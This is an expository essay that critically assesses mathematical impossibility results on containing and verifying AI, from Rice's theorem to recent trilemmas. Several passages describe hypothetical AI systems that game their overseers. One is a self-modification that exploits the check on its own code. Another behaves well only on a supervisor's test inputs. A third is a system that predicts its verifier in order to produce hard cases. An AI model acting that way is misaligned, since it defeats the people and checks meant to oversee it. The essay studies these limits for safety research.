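Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines, which anyone can check. It also does not cover speed, because two programs with identical outputs can take different times to produce them. These exceptions are useful for safety. For example, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever send data to a stranger, because that depends on the program's behaviour. But it is easy to check that a program's text contains no instruction for sending data, and any program that passes will never send data to a stranger. The check also rejects harmless programs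 that send data only to their owners.

### A program that computes and then does harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies Turing's result to AI. It considers a program R that receives a description D of the state of the world and acts on the world. Containing R requires two functions, Harm and Control. Harm must determine whether running R on D would harm people, and Control must block the run if it would and allow it otherwise. Harm must not hurt anyone in the process, so it has to predict the outcome in isolation.

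They prove that no algorithm can perform Harm's task for every program:

1. Take any program T and any input I. Running T on I inside an isolated computer hurts nobody.
2. Write a program called HaltHarm that runs T on I and then performs some harmful action, such as opening a dam's floodgates without warning.
3. If T halts, HaltHarm goes on to open the floodgates. If T runs for ever, HaltHarm never gets that far. HaltHarm is therefore harmful exactly when T halts.
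4. Suppose an algorithm could decide harm for every program. Its verdict on HaltHarm would reveal whether T halts on I, whatever T and I are.
5. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this, so no algorithm can decide harm for every program.

The proof is valid, but it relies on a strict definition of containment, under which Control must allow every harmless run. An operator could contain HaltHarm perfectly by blocking every program that contains a command to open the floodgates, but he would also block some versions that would never have reached the command. Alfonseca and colleagues have therefore shown only that no procedure can block every harmful run while allowing every harmless one, which is a much weaker result than their title suggests.

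To extend the result from programs in general to a superintelligence, the proof assumes that the superintelligence can simulate any program, that its input may contain any program, and that its language includes at least one harmful operation. But a system that can simulate any program will not necessarily carry out that program's harmful commands. A web browser can run almost any computation that a web page contains, yet the page cannot open a floodgate if the browser has no connection to one. A superintelligence might likewise be able to work through every step of HaltHarm but never perform the last, harmful one. The correct verdict on such a system would be "harmless" for every input, whether or not T halts. The proof does not settle whether anyone could build or recognise such a system.

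Alfonseca and colleagues concede that Turing's theorem rules out only a method that predicts every program, and that some programs are predictable. They also expect that, at best, a verifier could have an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. Tossing coins made the consensus protocols work, but Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that it does not help a verifier. If a verifier that tosses coins were right with probability at least 2/3 on every program, an ordinary algorithm could work through the possible coin tosses, add up the probabilities and always find the right verdict, which is impossible. A small error rate is therefore possible only as an average over some collection of programs, and it depends on which programs are in the collection.

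### What watching can confirm

Pérez-Acle, of Universidad San Sebastián in Chile, considers safe and unsafe programs separately. An AI assistant writes small programs, and a gatekeeper decides whether each may run. He calls a category of programs confirmable if some procedure eventually confirms every program in it and never confirms any other program, though it may run forever on those others. He compares the procedure to a smoke alarm, which is conclusive only when it rings.

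He applies this test to three rules:

| Rule | Are all violations confirmable? | Is all compliance confirmable? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secret memos the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every customer | No | No |

The gatekeeper can confirm that a program breaks the rule about the safe by running it until the safe opens. Confirming that a program obeys the rule is harder, because a version of HaltHarm that opens a safe instead of floodgates obeys it exactly when T runs for ever, and no procedure can confirm that for every T.

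No procedure can confirm every case of compliance with the confidentiality rule, and none can confirm every leak. Consider a program that runs T and then publishes its memo. It keeps the memo secret only if T never halts, so confirming compliance would again mean confirming that T runs for ever. Now consider a program that publishes the word "done" at once if it receives memo A, but runs T before publishing "done" if it receives memo B. Pérez-Acle's rule ignores timing, so if T halts, the two reports are the same and nothing has leaked. If T runs for ever, the report for memo B stays blank, which reveals which memo the program received. Confirming the leak therefore also means confirming that T never halts.

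The rule about customers fails in a similar way. Suppose a program numbers its customers and, for customer *n*, runs T for *n* steps. It replies if T is still running after those steps and ignores the customer otherwise. Every customer gets a reply exactly when T runs for ever. Another program runs T to the end before it replies to anyone, so it breaks the rule exactly when T runs for ever. No procedure can therefore confirm compliance for every program that follows the rule, or violation for every program that breaks it.

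The general reason is that evidence is finite. Pérez-Acle proves that a category of visible behaviour can be confirmed only if a finite record is enough to establish that a program belongs to it, whatever the program does afterwards. For example, an auditor can confirm from a log that a program has opened a safe, but cannot confirm from any log that it never will, because the next entry may record the opening. He advises rule-makers to require something that a program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts.

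This also limits guarantees in the sense of premise 1, which are proofs. A machine can check a formal proof in finite time. Suppose that, under some fixed and sound rules of proof, every program that never opens the safe could be proved never to open it. A computer could then go through all possible proofs one by one and eventually confirm every such program, which is impossible. So under any fixed and sound rules of proof, some safe programs cannot be proved safe.

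Pérez-Acle shows how to write a safe program that a given verifier cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. Any such certificate would be false, because finding it would make the program open the safe, so sound rules do not produce one. The search therefore never ends, the safe stays shut, and the program is safe but uncertified. The program is only slightly longer than the verifier.

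A simpler example uses Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. Mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted it, though computer searches have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸. Pérez-Acle describes a program that checks the even numbers in order and opens the safe if it finds an exception. The program would take only a few lines of code, and any programmer could see what it does. But it obeys the rule if and only if the conjecture is true, so anyone who certified it would have proved the conjecture.

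The Goldbach program shows that clear code can be hard to verify, but not that verification is impossible, since a mathematician may yet prove the conjecture. The program is probably safe, because most mathematicians expect the conjecture to be true.

### Time limits and finite machines

Real computers have finite memory, and their operators can set time limits. Either restriction makes the rule about the safe decidable. If the rule covers only a program's first million steps, the gatekeeper can run the program for a million steps in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and see whether it tries to open the safe.

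Pérez-Acle proves that no verifier can be right about every program and always finish well before the time limit, even if it reads the code instead of running it. Suppose a verifier always finished that early. Someone could then write a program that runs the verifier on the program's own text and does the opposite of the verdict. It opens the safe if the verdict is "safe" and does nothing if the verdict is "unsafe", so the verdict is wrong either way. A verifier that is always right must therefore spend roughly the whole time limit on this program. The program is short, since its length grows only with the number of digits in the time limit.

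Finite memory has a similar effect. A machine with *m* bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states. If it has run for 2ᵐ steps without opening the safe, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat the same loop from then on. In principle, then, a gatekeeper can verify that the machine will never open the safe by waiting long enough. But 300 bits, about 40 characters of text, allow around 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Pérez-Acle shows that for some small programs, an always-correct verifier needs a number of steps on that scale. These are worst cases, and his simulations suggest that randomly chosen programs seldom require nearly as many.

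*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) also considers finite machines, which Melo and colleagues had proposed as a way around the halting problem. Gumbau Mezquita, of University Jaume I in Spain, concedes that an exhaustive search can in principle decide whether any single, fixed finite system is safe, but adds that the search may be infeasible in practice. Chess, for example, has about 10⁴⁴ positions, too many for any computer to work through.

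His main objection rests on a theorem from 1950. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list all the sentences of formal logic that are true of every finite structure (a table or a network, for example).

The proof again relies on the halting problem. For any program M, a logician can write a sentence that describes a grid with time along one side and memory along the other. Each row must follow from the one before by M's instructions, and M must have halted by the last row. A run that halts uses finite time and memory, so some finite grid fits the description exactly when M halts. If M runs for ever, no finite grid fits, so the sentence's negation is true of every finite structure. An algorithm that listed every sentence true of all finite structures would therefore eventually confirm that M runs for ever whenever it does, which no algorithm can do for every program.

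Gumbau Mezquita concludes that people may be able to verify that a system is safe on one finite computer, but that no algorithm can settle, for every safety rule, whether a system is safe on all possible finite computers. The need for the second kind of certificate isn't obvious, since an engineer who installs a system in a particular data centre cares whether it is safe there. He argues that it is needed because a self-modifying system may turn into some other configuration. But if the system rewrites itself within its existing memory, every later version is one of the finitely many states that the exhaustive search already covers. His argument works only for a system that can keep adding hardware without limit, which containment is partly meant to prevent.

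### Systems that change themselves

A system that keeps learning may later behave differently from the version engineers verified. Gumbau Mezquita models this change as a rule that turns each version of a program into the next. He concludes that, even when one version has been certified as safe, no algorithm can determine in general whether the next will be safe too. A certificate could last only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and he regards such a system as narrow rather than general.

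His theorem does not quite prove this. He proves that it is undecidable whether an update leaves a program's status unchanged, so that a safe program stays safe or an unsafe one stays unsafe. But the whole difficulty may lie in finding out whether the present version is safe. In his example, "safe" means giving an output for every input, and the update removes every output except the one for input 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so anyone who knew that the present version was safe could immediately predict the result of the update.

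His conclusion is still true, and a different example proves it. Suppose the present version only prints the description of some computation and then stops, so it is plainly safe. The update replaces it with a program that carries out the printed computation and then opens the safe. The next version is safe exactly when the computation runs forever. So although every present version can correctly be certified as safe, no algorithm can determine in all cases whether the next version can be.

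*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner proof of a related result. It considers an AI system that proposes changes to itself and an automatic check that must accept or reject each change. Even when the current system is fixed and its quality is known, no such check can accept every real improvement and nothing else. A proposed new version can run the check on its own text, then perform badly if the check accepts it and well if the check rejects it, so the check must either accept a bad change or reject a good one.

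The paper acknowledges that this part is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. The proof is still useful because it describes the troublesome case, a proposal that exploits the check. The paper also proves that no procedure can always find an improvement when a list of proposals contains one. This task is easier than judging every proposal, but the program that generates the list can exploit the procedure in the same way.

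The guarantees hold again if people fix the length of each test and the number of proposals. A computer can then run every test and identify the improvements, but only as measured by those tests. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the measured score rises every round while the true score falls.

These proofs still allow safe self-modification by a system whose verifier sometimes rejects safe changes. Scrivens (2026) describes such a verifier in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*. It requires a measure of how far the system's behaviour is from anything unsafe, and a limit on how much a change in the system's parameters can alter that behaviour. Suppose the behaviour is 6 units away from danger and each unit of change in the parameters can move it by at most 3. Any update smaller than 2 units is then safe. The verifier accepts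 those updates and rejects all larger ones, including many harmless ones.

Scrivens tested the method on GPT-2, a small, old language model, with updates to 147,456 adjustable numbers. The verifier accepted about 35% of the safe updates and no unsafe ones, if his estimates of how fast the behaviour can change are correct. He could prove bounds on that speed, rather than estimate them, only for updates to at most 17,408 numbers. The method also needs a measurable boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, and nobody has defined one for harm to people. Still, the example shows that a system can go on changing under a sound verifier, although it misses some improvements.

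Gumbau Mezquita also argues that AI systems cannot solve the problem by supervising one another. A supervisor less general than the system it oversees will miss some of that system's behaviour. An equally general supervisor needs a supervisor of its own, so any finite chain of supervisors ends with an uncertified system.

This is a good argument against a supervisor that must work out for itself whether any given system is safe. It is weaker if the system being supervised must supply a proof of its own safety, because checking a proof can be much easier than finding one, just as a person can check a completed sudoku that they could not have solved. He also proves that weak supervisors can be fooled, but these supervisors see only a system's outputs on a finite set of test inputs. His evasive system behaves well on those inputs and badly on all others. That is a serious problem for anyone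 who relies on testing alone, but a supervisor that read the system's code might notice that the system treats the test inputs differently.

### Five kinds of impossibility result

Brcic and Yampolskiy collected dozens of results that set limits on AI and sorted them by the mechanism behind each. *Impossibility Results in AI* has five categories:

| Category | Source of the limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
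| Deduction | Finite rules of reasoning cannot settle every truth | Rice's theorem |
| Indistinguishability | Different hidden causes can produce the same data | Inferring a system's internal state from its outputs |
| Induction | Limited experience fits many explanations | "No free lunch" theorems, by which no learning method is best on average over all possible problems |
| Trade-offs | Desirable properties conflict | Arrow's theorem |
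| Intractability | A solution would take too much time or memory | Some problems that no algorithm can learn efficiently |

The survey puts Arrow's theorem under trade-offs, along with the results on population ethics, but puts uncontainability and unverifiability under deduction. This difference matters for the comparison between AI and voting. Arrow's conditions conflict even for a small council with three options, whereas the conditions on a verifier conflict only because it has to cover infinitely many programs. For any finite list of programs, a table of correct verdicts exists, although it may be very hard to work out what the table should contain.

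The survey lists Rice's theorem and uncontainability as proven. The uncontrollability of AI is closer to what the five-line argument requires, but the survey lists it as proven only loosely and under "degenerate conditions".

Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the deductive results rule out 100% guarantees of security. They are right if this means that no single method can give a correct guarantee for every safe system. Some individual systems can still have one. For example, a program that only counts from 1 to 10 and stops is guaranteed never to open a safe.

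### No verifier for every system, or no system with a verifier

Changing the order of quantifiers (words such as "every" and "some") can change what a sentence means. On an ordinary street, where each lock has its own key, "No key opens every lock" is true, but "There is a lock that no key opens" is false.

The theorems in this section show that for every verifier there is some system on which it fails. No single system makes every verifier fail, because either a procedure that always returns "safe" or one that always returns "unsafe" is right about that system. This does not help anyone who does not know which one is right, but it means that a question about a single system is never undecidable in Turing's sense. The practical question is whether people can find a convincing proof for the particular system they are assessing.

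Even Pérez-Acle's program that searches for its own certificate does not defeat every verifier. It has no certificate under the rules it searches, but if those rules are sound, the argument that it has none also proves that it never opens the safe. People who trust the rules can therefore certify this program under a larger set of rules, though the larger set will have a similar gap for a different program.

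Premise 1 claims that nobody can guarantee the containment of autonomous general AI. Deriving it from these theorems would require showing that every such system is one that people cannot verify. Gumbau Mezquita tries to show this by appealing to generality, since a general system can run any computation. But the browser with no connection to the floodgates can also run any computation, and people can easily verify that no web page can use it to open them. Generality makes verification harder, perhaps much harder, but it does not rule out a proof.

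The theorems also do not show how often systems fail. A verifier that was wrong about one program in a trillion would still count as a failure under Turing's theorem, and Pérez-Acle states that his results give no probability of harm. Hard cases are rare among random programs, but this is only limited comfort because random programs are not written to defeat a verifier. The troublesome proposal that Moser and colleagues describe depends on predicting the check. A capable AI system that could predict its verifier might deliberately produce hard cases, so that they were no longer rare.

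The lack of a proof does not make a system dangerous. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee. Nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a chain of events that ends in a nuclear war, but people have good reason to expect that it won't. They doubt that anyone could be equally confident about a superintelligence, but they accept that computability theory cannot settle the matter.

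## Trilemmas proposed for AI

Several writers have presented the limits of AI as trilemmas. A trilemma is a claim that something can have at most two of three desirable properties, as in the slogan "pick any two" that made the CAP theorem famous. People have to give up something valuable only if the properties have exact definitions, all three conflict in every case covered, and no compromise between them is good enough.

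### Soundness, completeness and tractability

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, March 2026) adds tractability to soundness and completeness, and argues that no verifier of alignment can have all three properties. A verifier is tractable if its running time doesn't grow too quickly as systems get larger. The time may grow with the square or cube of a system's size, for example, but may not double with every added parameter. Gumbau Mezquita derives a trilemma from the same three properties.

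Agarwal treats alignment as a score between 0 and 1, and counts a system as aligned if its score is high enough. The definition doesn't specify what the score measures, but it requires that the score depend on the system's behaviour and that no finite set of test inputs be enough to determine it.

Any two of the properties are easy to combine, at least for simple networks. A verifier that passes everything is complete and fast. Programs that analyse a small neural network exactly are sound and complete but can take exponentially long. Programs that calculate rough limits on a network's output are fast and sound but fail to certify some safe networks. In Agarwal's view, all current alignment evaluations lack soundness, including benchmarks and red-teaming (in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour).

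The case against having all three rests on two barriers, which Agarwal considers independent. One is computational. Some AI architectures can in principle run any program, so Rice's theorem applies to them and no sound and complete verifier exists, however slow. For these, "pick two" is too generous, because giving up tractability does not make the other two properties achievable together. Language models in use have limited memory and precision, so Agarwal relies on a different result for them. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking certain properties of simple feedforward networks, in which signals pass once from input to output, is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method solves them in every case, but nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP.

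Agarwal's claim that every non-trivial property of these networks is hard to verify is too broad. For example, "outputs 1 when the input is 0" is a non-trivial property that anyone can check by running the network once. But alignment is presumably at least as complicated as the properties that Katz and colleagues studied.

The other barrier is a lack of information, since a fast verifier can try only a limited number of inputs. This limit let Gumbau Mezquita's evasive system fool its supervisors. Agarwal illustrates it with a classifier that receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold. The classifier counts as aligned if it outputs 1 for at least 95% of inputs, so its threshold must be 0.05 or lower. A classifier with a threshold of 0.04 is aligned and one with a threshold of 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only for inputs between 0.04 and 0.06.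 A verifier that tries no input in that range cannot tell them apart, so it is unsound if it passes both and incomplete if it rejects both.

But Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, not only its answers. A verifier can read the classifier's threshold and compare it with 0.05, which is sound, complete and almost instant. The proof therefore covers only verifiers that query the system without reading its parameters. If it also covered verifiers that read them, it would prove that P does not equal NP. This is because, if P equalled NP, a fast program could read a feedforward network's parameters and decide the properties that Katz and colleagues studied, and the second barrier would rule that program out. Agarwal claims that the barrier would hold even if P equalled NP, but this can be true only of verifiers that cannot read the parameters.

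Even a verifier that can only test inputs does better in this example than Agarwal suggests. It can test the input 0.05, for which the classifier outputs 1 exactly when its threshold is below 0.05, so it errs only by rejecting a classifier whose threshold is exactly 0.05. Agarwal proves that a verifier that tests *n* inputs may wrongly reject 1/(2(*n* + 1)) of all classifiers, or 5% with nine inputs. But that proof fixes the boundary between aligned and misaligned after the inputs have been chosen, whereas in practice the boundary would be known first. Real networks are much harder to test because nobody knows which inputs matter.

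These objections don't refute the trilemma, because it depends only on the first barrier. "No sound and complete verifier is fast" and "no sound and fast verifier is complete" both mean that no verifier is sound, complete and fast.

Agarwal also trained a small network, with two inputs and 32 hidden units, to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. It reached 95% accuracy on a grid of points. A fast and sound method certified this output throughout a box covering 49% of the region, but failed for boxes covering 64% or more. An exact check of such a network is easy, so this failure is not evidence of the trilemma. Each hidden unit switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines cut a plane into at most 529 pieces. Within each piece the output is linear, so its lowest value is at a corner, and a computer can check all the corners in a moment. The number of pieces grows only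 as about the square of the number of units, so a verifier for networks of this shape can be sound, complete and fast. Restricting the cases removes the conflict between these properties, as restricting voters to single-peaked preferences does in voting.

Soundness, completeness and tractability have exact definitions, and no verifier for general feedforward networks can have all three if P and NP differ. But this limit applies to verifiers, and it does not prevent any particular AI system from having a certificate. Agarwal also describes a continuous range of partial guarantees, and sensibly recommends that anyone who claims a system is safe should state which property they gave up and which inputs the claim covers. Agarwal thus treats the trilemma as a guide for engineers who intend to keep building.

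A similar trilemma concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of training chatbots on people's judgements. *Position* (2025) argues that this training cannot be representative, tractable and robust at once. The paper does not define how much of each property is enough in practice, so it does not establish how much developers would have to sacrifice.

### Safety, trust and general intelligence

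The next trilemma is about AI systems themselves. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can have all three of the properties in their title. They define them as follows:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know" as often as it likes.
- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe, whatever their reasons.
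- A system is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if, whenever a person can provably solve a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

Their main example is the task of judging whether a given program always finishes. The simplest version of the proof, for a system A that always responds and makes no random choices, goes like this:

1. Assume that A is safe and trusted.
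2. Write a program called Asker, which works like Contrary in the halting proof. It asks A whether Asker always finishes, loops for ever if A answers "yes", and stops at once otherwise.
3. A "yes" would therefore be false. A is safe, so it does not answer "yes".
4. Asker therefore stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning, and so can prove that Asker always finishes.
5. People can now solve a problem that A can never solve, so A is not an AGI.

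The full proof also covers systems that make random choices or sometimes fail to respond. Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning and for finding routes through a network.

The conditions are exact and the proof covers every AI system that is a computer program, so this trilemma is a theorem. But step 4 shows less about human ability than it seems to. Suppose a program asks Ann, who never makes a false claim, whether it will finish, then loops forever if she answers "yes" and stops otherwise. Ann can't answer "yes", but Bob, who is watching and trusts her, knows that the program will stop. He can say so because the program doesn't act on his answer, not because he is cleverer than Ann, and a second AI system could take his place. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that they have not shown people to be better reasoners than machines. They add that a new system could learn to answer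 correctly about Asker but would have a similar gap.

Trust also plays a strange role. If people stopped trusting A, they would lose their proof that Asker finishes, so A would no longer fall short of them on that question. A would come closer to being an AGI because people knew less, even though A itself had not changed.

A system that is "safe" in this sense could still cause a catastrophe. An AI system that gave a terrorist correct instructions for making nerve gas would be safe, since every claim it made was true. So would one that opened a dam's floodgates without making any claim. A system that wrongly claimed that some harmless program never finishes would be unsafe, even if nobody acted on the mistake. In a later version of the paper, Panigrahy and Sharan renamed "safe" as "accurate" and "AGI" as "human-level reasoning". The new names fit the definitions much better and make it harder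 to read the result as a warning about disaster.

One of their theorems does mention harm, because the system's task is to judge whether other programs ever enter certain harmful states. But the theorem assumes that the system never enters those states itself, and shows only that it must sometimes answer "don't know" about another program. This limitation does not support the premise that uncontained AI ends in catastrophe.

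Letting the system make mistakes does not help either, at least in the way that Panigrahy and Sharan considered. They allowed a system to answer "halts" at random, as long as its chance of doing so is within 25 percentage points of the program's real chance of halting. If the system always responds, there is still a program that provably halts with at least 99% probability, but the system must always answer "don't know" about it. This looser requirement still applies to every program separately. A system that only had to be right about most programs could be wrong about Asker with little effect on its average.

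A safe and trusted system that solved every problem except Asker would not be an AGI by this definition, but it would presumably be worth having. Panigrahy and Sharan concede that such a system could solve "a vast number of interesting instances". They also speculate that general-purpose systems might face questions about themselves in ordinary use. An AI agent that manages a company's software might well have to predict whether a process that depends on its own decisions will finish, but it could answer "don't know" and leave the question to somebody else.

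### The Alignment Trap

*The Alignment Trap*, a preprint by Yao (2025), is closer to the five-line argument because it ends with a choice about what society should do. Yao argues that as an AI system becomes more capable, it could do more damage, so people will demand ever lower error rates, but it also becomes harder to verify that the system meets them.

The second claim rests on TAUTOLOGY, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula is true whatever the facts are. "It is raining or it is not raining" is a tautology, but "it is raining or it is windy" is not, because it is false on a dry, calm day. TAUTOLOGY is about as hard as the NP-complete problems, and if P and NP differ, no fast method solves it for all formulas.

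Yao turns any formula into a policy, meaning a rule for how an AI system acts on each input:

1. Take a formula with *m* variables, each of which is either true or false.
2. Build a policy that receives a value for each variable. It acts safely if those values make the formula true, and unsafely if they make it false.
3. The policy is safe for every input exactly when the formula is a tautology.
4. A fast method for verifying perfect safety would therefore be a fast method for TAUTOLOGY.

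This is correct, and Yao extends it to some verifiers that tolerate errors. A formula that is not a tautology is false for at least one of the 2ᵐ possible inputs, so the policy's error rate is either zero or at least 2⁻ᵐ. If people tolerate only error rates below 2⁻ᵐ, the verifier still has to tell these two cases apart, which is as hard as before. But if they tolerate a higher rate, a policy with a single unsafe input is acceptable and the verifier no longer has to find that input, so the proof no longer shows that verification is hard.

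Yao uses *m* to measure how expressive a system is, meaning how complicated its behaviour can be. With 10 variables, 2⁻ᵐ is about one in a thousand. With 30 it is about one in a billion, and with 100 it is less than one in 10³⁰. The more expressive the system, the smaller the error rates for which the proof shows anything. By Yao's own formula, an error rate of one in a billion lies outside this range for any system with 30 or more variables. Yet he expects society to demand an error rate of at most one in a billion for high-impact systems, and writes that such requirements fall "squarely within this intractable region" for any sufficiently complex system.

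Outside it, random testing is a practical alternative. If a system's true error rate is one in a billion or more, the chance that it gets through 3 billion independent trials without an error is at most about 5%. Testers who see no failure in 3 billion such trials can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in a billion. The number of trials does not grow with *m*, and a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second would complete them in about 35 days. The result is evidence, not a guarantee in the sense of premise 1, and it depends on testers recognising every error and drawing their inputs from the same range as the system will meet in use.

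Yao also argues that an error rate of one in a billion would be alarming. He calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions a second at that rate would fail catastrophically about every 11.6 days, or 31 times a year. But this is the frequency of errors, not catastrophes. He defines an error as any output that does some harm, and a catastrophe as one whose harm exceeds a critical level. All 31 errors could therefore be minor, such as being rude to a customer.

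If every error were a catastrophe, an error rate of one in a billion would be much too high. To keep the chance of a catastrophe in a century below about 1%, the same system would need an error rate of around 3 in 10¹⁵. Testing for that rate at 1,000 trials a second would take some 30,000 years, although a million copies running in parallel could do it in under two weeks. Random testing could therefore still work, but for the worst kinds of harm it would take a very large number of trials, and nobody could run them where an error would cause a real catastrophe.

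#### Larger errors and worst cases

In a separate theorem, Yao claims that if perfectly safe policies take up no volume among all possible policies, then neither do policies with an error rate below 1%, or below any other limit. The proof assumes that every policy that meets a loose limit also meets a strict one, when only the reverse is true. For example, a policy with an error rate of 0.5% meets the 1% limit but is not perfectly safe.

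Yao's simulation contradicts the theorem. He picked 50,000 simple policies at random and found that 186 of them (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. If such policies took up no volume, he should have found none.

His better reply to people who trust average performance is that a capable system with bad goals will look for the unusual cases its makers missed, rather than meet inputs at random. One unsafe input in a trillion might never come up in testing, yet a clever system or a human attacker could steer towards it on the first day. But this objection concerns the hardest inputs for a given policy, whereas the proof from TAUTOLOGY is about which policies are hardest to verify. The objection is a reason to distrust random tests, but it does not show that verification is impossible at ordinary error rates. It also assumes that the system has bad goals, which is part of what people want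 to find out.

#### Do safe networks take up no volume?

Yao's boldest mathematical claim is that the set of robustly safe ReLU networks has measure zero. A set has measure zero if it takes up no volume, like a line on a dartboard, which a perfectly sharp dart thrown at random has no chance of hitting. ReLU networks are a common kind in which each hidden unit outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on.

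A network that always gives the same safe output is an easy test of the proof, and it might violate one of the proof's assumptions. The proof uses a safety margin, the distance from the inputs the network can receive to the nearest point where its decision would change, and assumes that adjusting the network's parameters shifts this margin. If the network's decision would stay the same for any number at all, there is no such point, so Yao could set that network aside as a special case.

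A different network might control a floodgate. It receives a water level between 0 and 1, subtracts 3, and opens the gate if the result is positive. The gate therefore always stays shut, which we can assume is the safe decision. The decision would change only at a level of 3, so the margin is 2. If the network is adjusted slightly to subtract 2.9, the margin shifts to 1.9, as the assumption requires. If robust safety means a margin of at least 1, the adjusted network is still safe, and so is every other network whose parameters are close enough to these. These networks fill a small volume of parameter space, so the theorem is false even when its assumption holds.

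The proof is flawed because Yao shows only that some adjustment would make the network unsafe. To establish measure zero, he would have to find unsafe networks arbitrarily close to almost every safe one. Here a designer could change the 3 to any number above 2 and the network would stay safe.

A floodgate controller that never opens the gate is useless, and one might hope to prove that useful networks are different. Yao (2025) attempts this in a later preprint, *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, arguing that any useful network must have "catastrophic" failures. In that paper, however, "catastrophic" describes a large change in output after a small change in input. A smoke alarm behaves this way when it goes from silence to ringing, and it would be useless otherwise. Some abrupt changes are dangerous, such as when a few altered pixels make a car misread a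 road sign, but an abrupt change is not in itself a catastrophe in the sense of premise 3.

#### Three options

Yao thinks that his theorems confirm a simpler paradox. Developers use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules for good behaviour. But to teach a system those rules, he argues, they need a comprehensive set of examples, which they could produce only if they already knew all the rules. This overlooks that people normally teach by example without being able to state the rules. A parent can point out dogs to a child without being able to define a dog. The child may still misjudge an unusual breed, so the paradox is a fair reason to doubt that learning from examples can guarantee safety, but it doesn't show that safe learning is a contradiction.

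Yao uses these results to derive what he calls a strategic trilemma. Society can keep AI systems limited enough for people to verify, accept a risk that nobody can rule out, or develop approaches to safety that do not depend on verifying behaviour.

Yao's three options are policies, rather than properties of which a system can have at most two. A government could follow all three at once by limiting the most dangerous systems, tolerating a small risk from the others and paying for research. "Accept risk" covers everything from releasing an untested system to releasing one that has passed 3 billion trials. The list covers every possibility only because the third option amounts to finding something better. The five-line argument rules out anything better, so Yao's conclusion is weaker than premise 4. His first option is also milder than forgoing autonomous general AI, since it allows any system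 that people can verify.

### Generality, agency and alignment

According to an informal trilemma that has circulated on internet forums, an AI system can fully have only two of three properties: generality, agency (pursuing goals on its own), and alignment. A system that only answers questions can be general and aligned because it does nothing by itself. A self-driving car can be an aligned agent because it has only one job. Nobody knows how to align a system that is both general and an agent.

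This trilemma was proposed as a conjecture, with the caveat that better alignment methods may overcome it. "Conjecture" is a fair description, because "general", "agent" and "aligned" have no exact definitions here and the support comes from a survey of existing designs. A survey can't show that a future design would fail, just as Condorcet's cycle could not show that every voting method would. All three properties also come in degrees. A system that books travel and answers email, but asks before it spends money, has some generality and some agency, and the conjecture gives no way to work out how much alignment it must lack.

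The idea is more useful as practical advice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats autonomy, generality and intelligence as properties that designers can limit separately, and describes many ways to do so. One of its examples is a future car that drives better than any human. The car would be highly autonomous and highly intelligent at driving, but it would pose a negligible risk of loss of control because it could do little else. The paper reports that the most advanced systems have instead become more autonomous, general and intelligent, and that criminals have increasingly used them, for instance to automate cyberattacks. These trends are a reason for concern, but they do not confirm the conjecture, because a system that helps a criminal may be doing exactly what its user wants.

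Barta (2023), in *The Tri-Opti Compatibility Problem for Godlike Superintelligence*, goes further and calls an argument of this kind an impossibility theorem. Theologians have long debated whether God could be all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good in a world that contains evil. By analogy, Barta argues in this draft that no superintelligence could be at once as capable, as knowledgeable and as well aligned as physics allows. His argument depends on the premise that some physical constraint keeps these three maxima from coinciding, which is almost the conclusion itself. He supports the premise with the observation that designers can seldom optimise several things at once, and with imagined cases, such as a mind that learns so much that it stops believing in morality. He grants that the three might coincide.

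Even if Barta is right, the loss could be tiny. He compares superintelligence to chemical purification, which can make a material very pure but never perfectly pure. An AI system that came as close to perfect goodness would be very welcome.

### How close the trilemmas come to Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem has exact conditions, and its proof covers every method that works from voters' rankings alone. The trilemmas compare as follows:

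| Trilemma | Exact conditions? | Proven conflict? | What lies in between? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal: a sound, complete and tractable verifier | Yes, except for "aligned" | Yes, for feedforward networks if P and NP differ | Verifiers that miss some safe systems |
| Panigrahy and Sharan: a safe, trusted AGI | Yes | Yes | Systems that fail on very few problems |
| Yao: limit capability, accept risk or find new methods | No | No; the proof concerns only very small error rates | Any mixture of the three |
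| Generality, agency and alignment | No | No | Some of each |

Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem is the closest match to Arrow's. Arrow showed that every method that meets his other conditions fails for some set of rankings, and Panigrahy and Sharan showed that every safe and trusted system fails on some problem. Arrow's failures matter more, because three councillors with ordinary tastes can produce Condorcet's cycle by accident, while Asker exists only if somebody writes a program that consults the system about itself and then contradicts the answer. Agarwal's trilemma is also proved, if we set aside the second barrier. It resembles a theorem about election inspectors more than one about elections, since it limits what a general-purpose checker can do and leaves open which systems are safe.

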